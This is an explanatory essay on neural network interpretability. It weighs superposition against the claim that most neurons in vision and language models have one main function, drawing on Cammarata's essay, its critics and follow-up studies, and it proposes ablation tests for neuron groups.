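Superposition adds the claim that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which none of the five codes requires. A layer with $n$ neurons has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than $n$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, reading along the other two directions gives −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When two concepts are present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If each concept occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, a concept that is present occurs with another only about 2 per cent of the time, so the arrangement usually works.

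Overlap therefore matters mostly when concepts occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two learned features as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. For example, an overlap of 0.1 between two features that are both active on 10 per cent of inputs, with an average product of 1, gives an interference of 0.01. An overlap of 0.5 gives the same result if the features are both active on only 0.1 per cent of inputs, with an average product of 20. Two features that are never active together do not interfere at all, however much they overlap. The preprint tests this measure on SAE features, not on neuron groups.

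Ablating a shared neuron damages the concepts that use it, even if those concepts never occur together. Losing neuron 1, for example, affects the representations of both cats and chairs even if the two never appear in the same sentence. So if ablating one concept's neurons also damages another concept, that is evidence that the two share neurons, but not that they interfere when the model runs normally.

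Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats the two as related but distinct. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two concepts, with activations of (1, 1) for one concept and (1, −1) for the other. Both neurons respond to both concepts, so they look polysemantic. But the layer has no more concepts than neurons, and the two directions are perpendicular, so the sum and difference of the activations recover each concept exactly. The code for cats, chairs and bread does not need superposition either, since it has three neurons for three concepts.

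A neuron may also track one thing that observers have not recognised. A commenter on the same post imagines a neuron that becomes more active both when a physical system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix. An observer might call this neuron polysemantic, although it measures only entropy.

To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons and that later layers read them separately. Finding unrelated features that disturb each other is weaker evidence. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) looked for such pairs in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Interventions based on the interference patterns that both models shared also had predictable effects on much larger Llama and Gemma models. The patterns therefore don't come purely from each model packing unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. They might reflect statistics shared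 by the models' training texts, or relationships between features that only look unrelated.

### The dispute over single neurons

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition, an explanation he helped develop, was the wrong one for the best-known polysemantic neurons. For example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape that they share. He also revisits a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over unrelated dog neurons, so that later layers could recover the car from the combination. He now says that nothing in the network reads this combination, so it is not a combination code.

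According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a news aggregator's summary, a 30 October revision clarified that the first neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Whether the neuron has one job or two therefore depends partly on how a job is defined.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related offshoots during training. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks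 had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a gated neuron's activation. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Because the audit counts poles rather than neurons, a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one per pole, would count as two poles with one main job each. Two inputs that share a neuron might also use opposite poles, and overlap counts based on the absolute value of attribution would miss this difference.

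The figure also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. The strongest activations of one neuron concern the *Titanic*, while weaker ones bring in other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote and says that a single score is not very important. An earlier OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, so the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not like-for-like, as the newsletter thezvi notes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as one meaning.

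According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda has said publicly that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, that several of its examples still look polysemantic, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that explaining some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. Its example is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear description, because it is about combinations of neurons.

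Part of the disagreement comes from the word "monosemantic", which describes a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from ICML 2026, lists five criteria that researchers use for it:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role.
- It cannot be split into smaller components.

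A neuron can have a consistent effect on the output even when its inputs vary. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. These inputs have little in common apart from the name, and the automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". *NeuronScope* (2026), which clusters the conditions that activate a neuron, separates contextual causation from prepositional usage in one of its examples. Splitting neurons by their inputs in this way will tend to find more meanings than looking at their outputs.

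Cammarata also prefers to look at what a neuron does. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run. On this view, "monosemanticity is almost the wrong question," and he suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

The follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It groups the small circuits that a neuron takes part in into clusters called modes. Some neurons have one mode and others have several, such as a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The tests of neuron descriptions include predicting when the neuron fires and writing new inputs for it. All five authors, including Cammarata, work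 at Goodfire, so this is not an independent replication.

The paper also includes two case studies of how models distinguish a neuron's different meanings. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so information from elsewhere in the model must determine which meaning applies. Understanding such neurons requires a description of the group, even if each of its members is well described.

Shone and Dunlap, working outside Goodfire, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the code for cats, chairs and bread, neuron 1 would push the output towards both "cat" and "chair" whenever it was active, so such cases should be common if models relied heavily on this kind of code for unrelated concepts. The low rate is evidence against such reliance, as long as the method also detects weak contributions.

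### What the two views predict about groups

If most neurons serve a single function, each neuron in a group should make sense on its own, and researchers should be able to predict from the neurons' descriptions what goes wrong when one is removed. If superposition is common, researchers will learn little about the group from those descriptions, and removing one neuron will damage several unrelated concepts.

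Readable neurons can still form a combination code. Suppose three neurons detect whether a country is European, an island state and a monarchy.

| Country | European | Island | Monarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ireland | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron detects one clear property, but no single neuron identifies a country. Setting the monarchy neuron to zero turns Spain's pattern into France's, and the United Kingdom's into Ireland's. What the neuron detects explains these errors, whereas nothing about cats explains why removing neuron 1 confuses them with bread. To distinguish the two views, researchers could ablate neurons that several groups share and check whether the affected concepts are related, and whether a description of the neuron written beforehand predicts the errors.

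Small models would be well suited to this test. Cammarata's results on image models suggest that a network with less room has neurons for broader categories, so more similar concepts should share more neurons. Superposition predicts more sharing between unrelated concepts that seldom occur together. Nobody has yet compared these predictions directly for neuron groups in language models.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some practical evidence on whether single neurons are enough. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of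 that gap may arise because the information is spread over more neurons than the researchers chose, although the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

### Groups confined to a phrase or a task

Many of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found detect a phrase, such as "each other", but a concept in the sense used here must be expressible in different words.

It is less clear whether the "an" neurons represent a concept. They could represent a property with two values, whether or not the next word must begin with a vowel sound, but the evidence doesn't separate this property from the token "an" itself. The instruction "Name a fruit that begins with a vowel" imposes a similar requirement without the article. If the same neurons mattered for the answer "apple", the evidence for a concept would be much stronger.

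Recursive generalisation suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between representing a concept and representing a spelling. Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron responds to both the abbreviation and the full phrase, so it detects the same meaning in different words. If it still fires on "iy" in unrelated words, it partly represents a concept and partly a spelling, and the tests with controlled wording will give mixed results.

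A group that works in only one task can still represent a concept within that task. Suppose one group holds the country in questions about capitals and another holds it in questions about currencies. Patching either group with its values from a question about Japan makes the model give the right answer for Japan, but only in that group's task. Each group then represents the country locally, and the model has no single group it reuses for the concept. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether a large enough network would dedicate one unit to every property of its input, and argues that the strong version of this idea is probably untrue. If so, some concepts may have only local groups.

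Whether a group carries content also depends on which inputs the researcher compares. Yavuz's twelve neurons barely varied between questions about capitals, but they might take other values when the model translates a sentence or continues a story. They would then carry information about the task, for example that the model has to choose between two lettered options. Replacing their activations with those from another capital question could not reveal this, because both questions belong to the same task. Replacing them with activations from a different task could reveal it, if the model then stopped answering with a letter.
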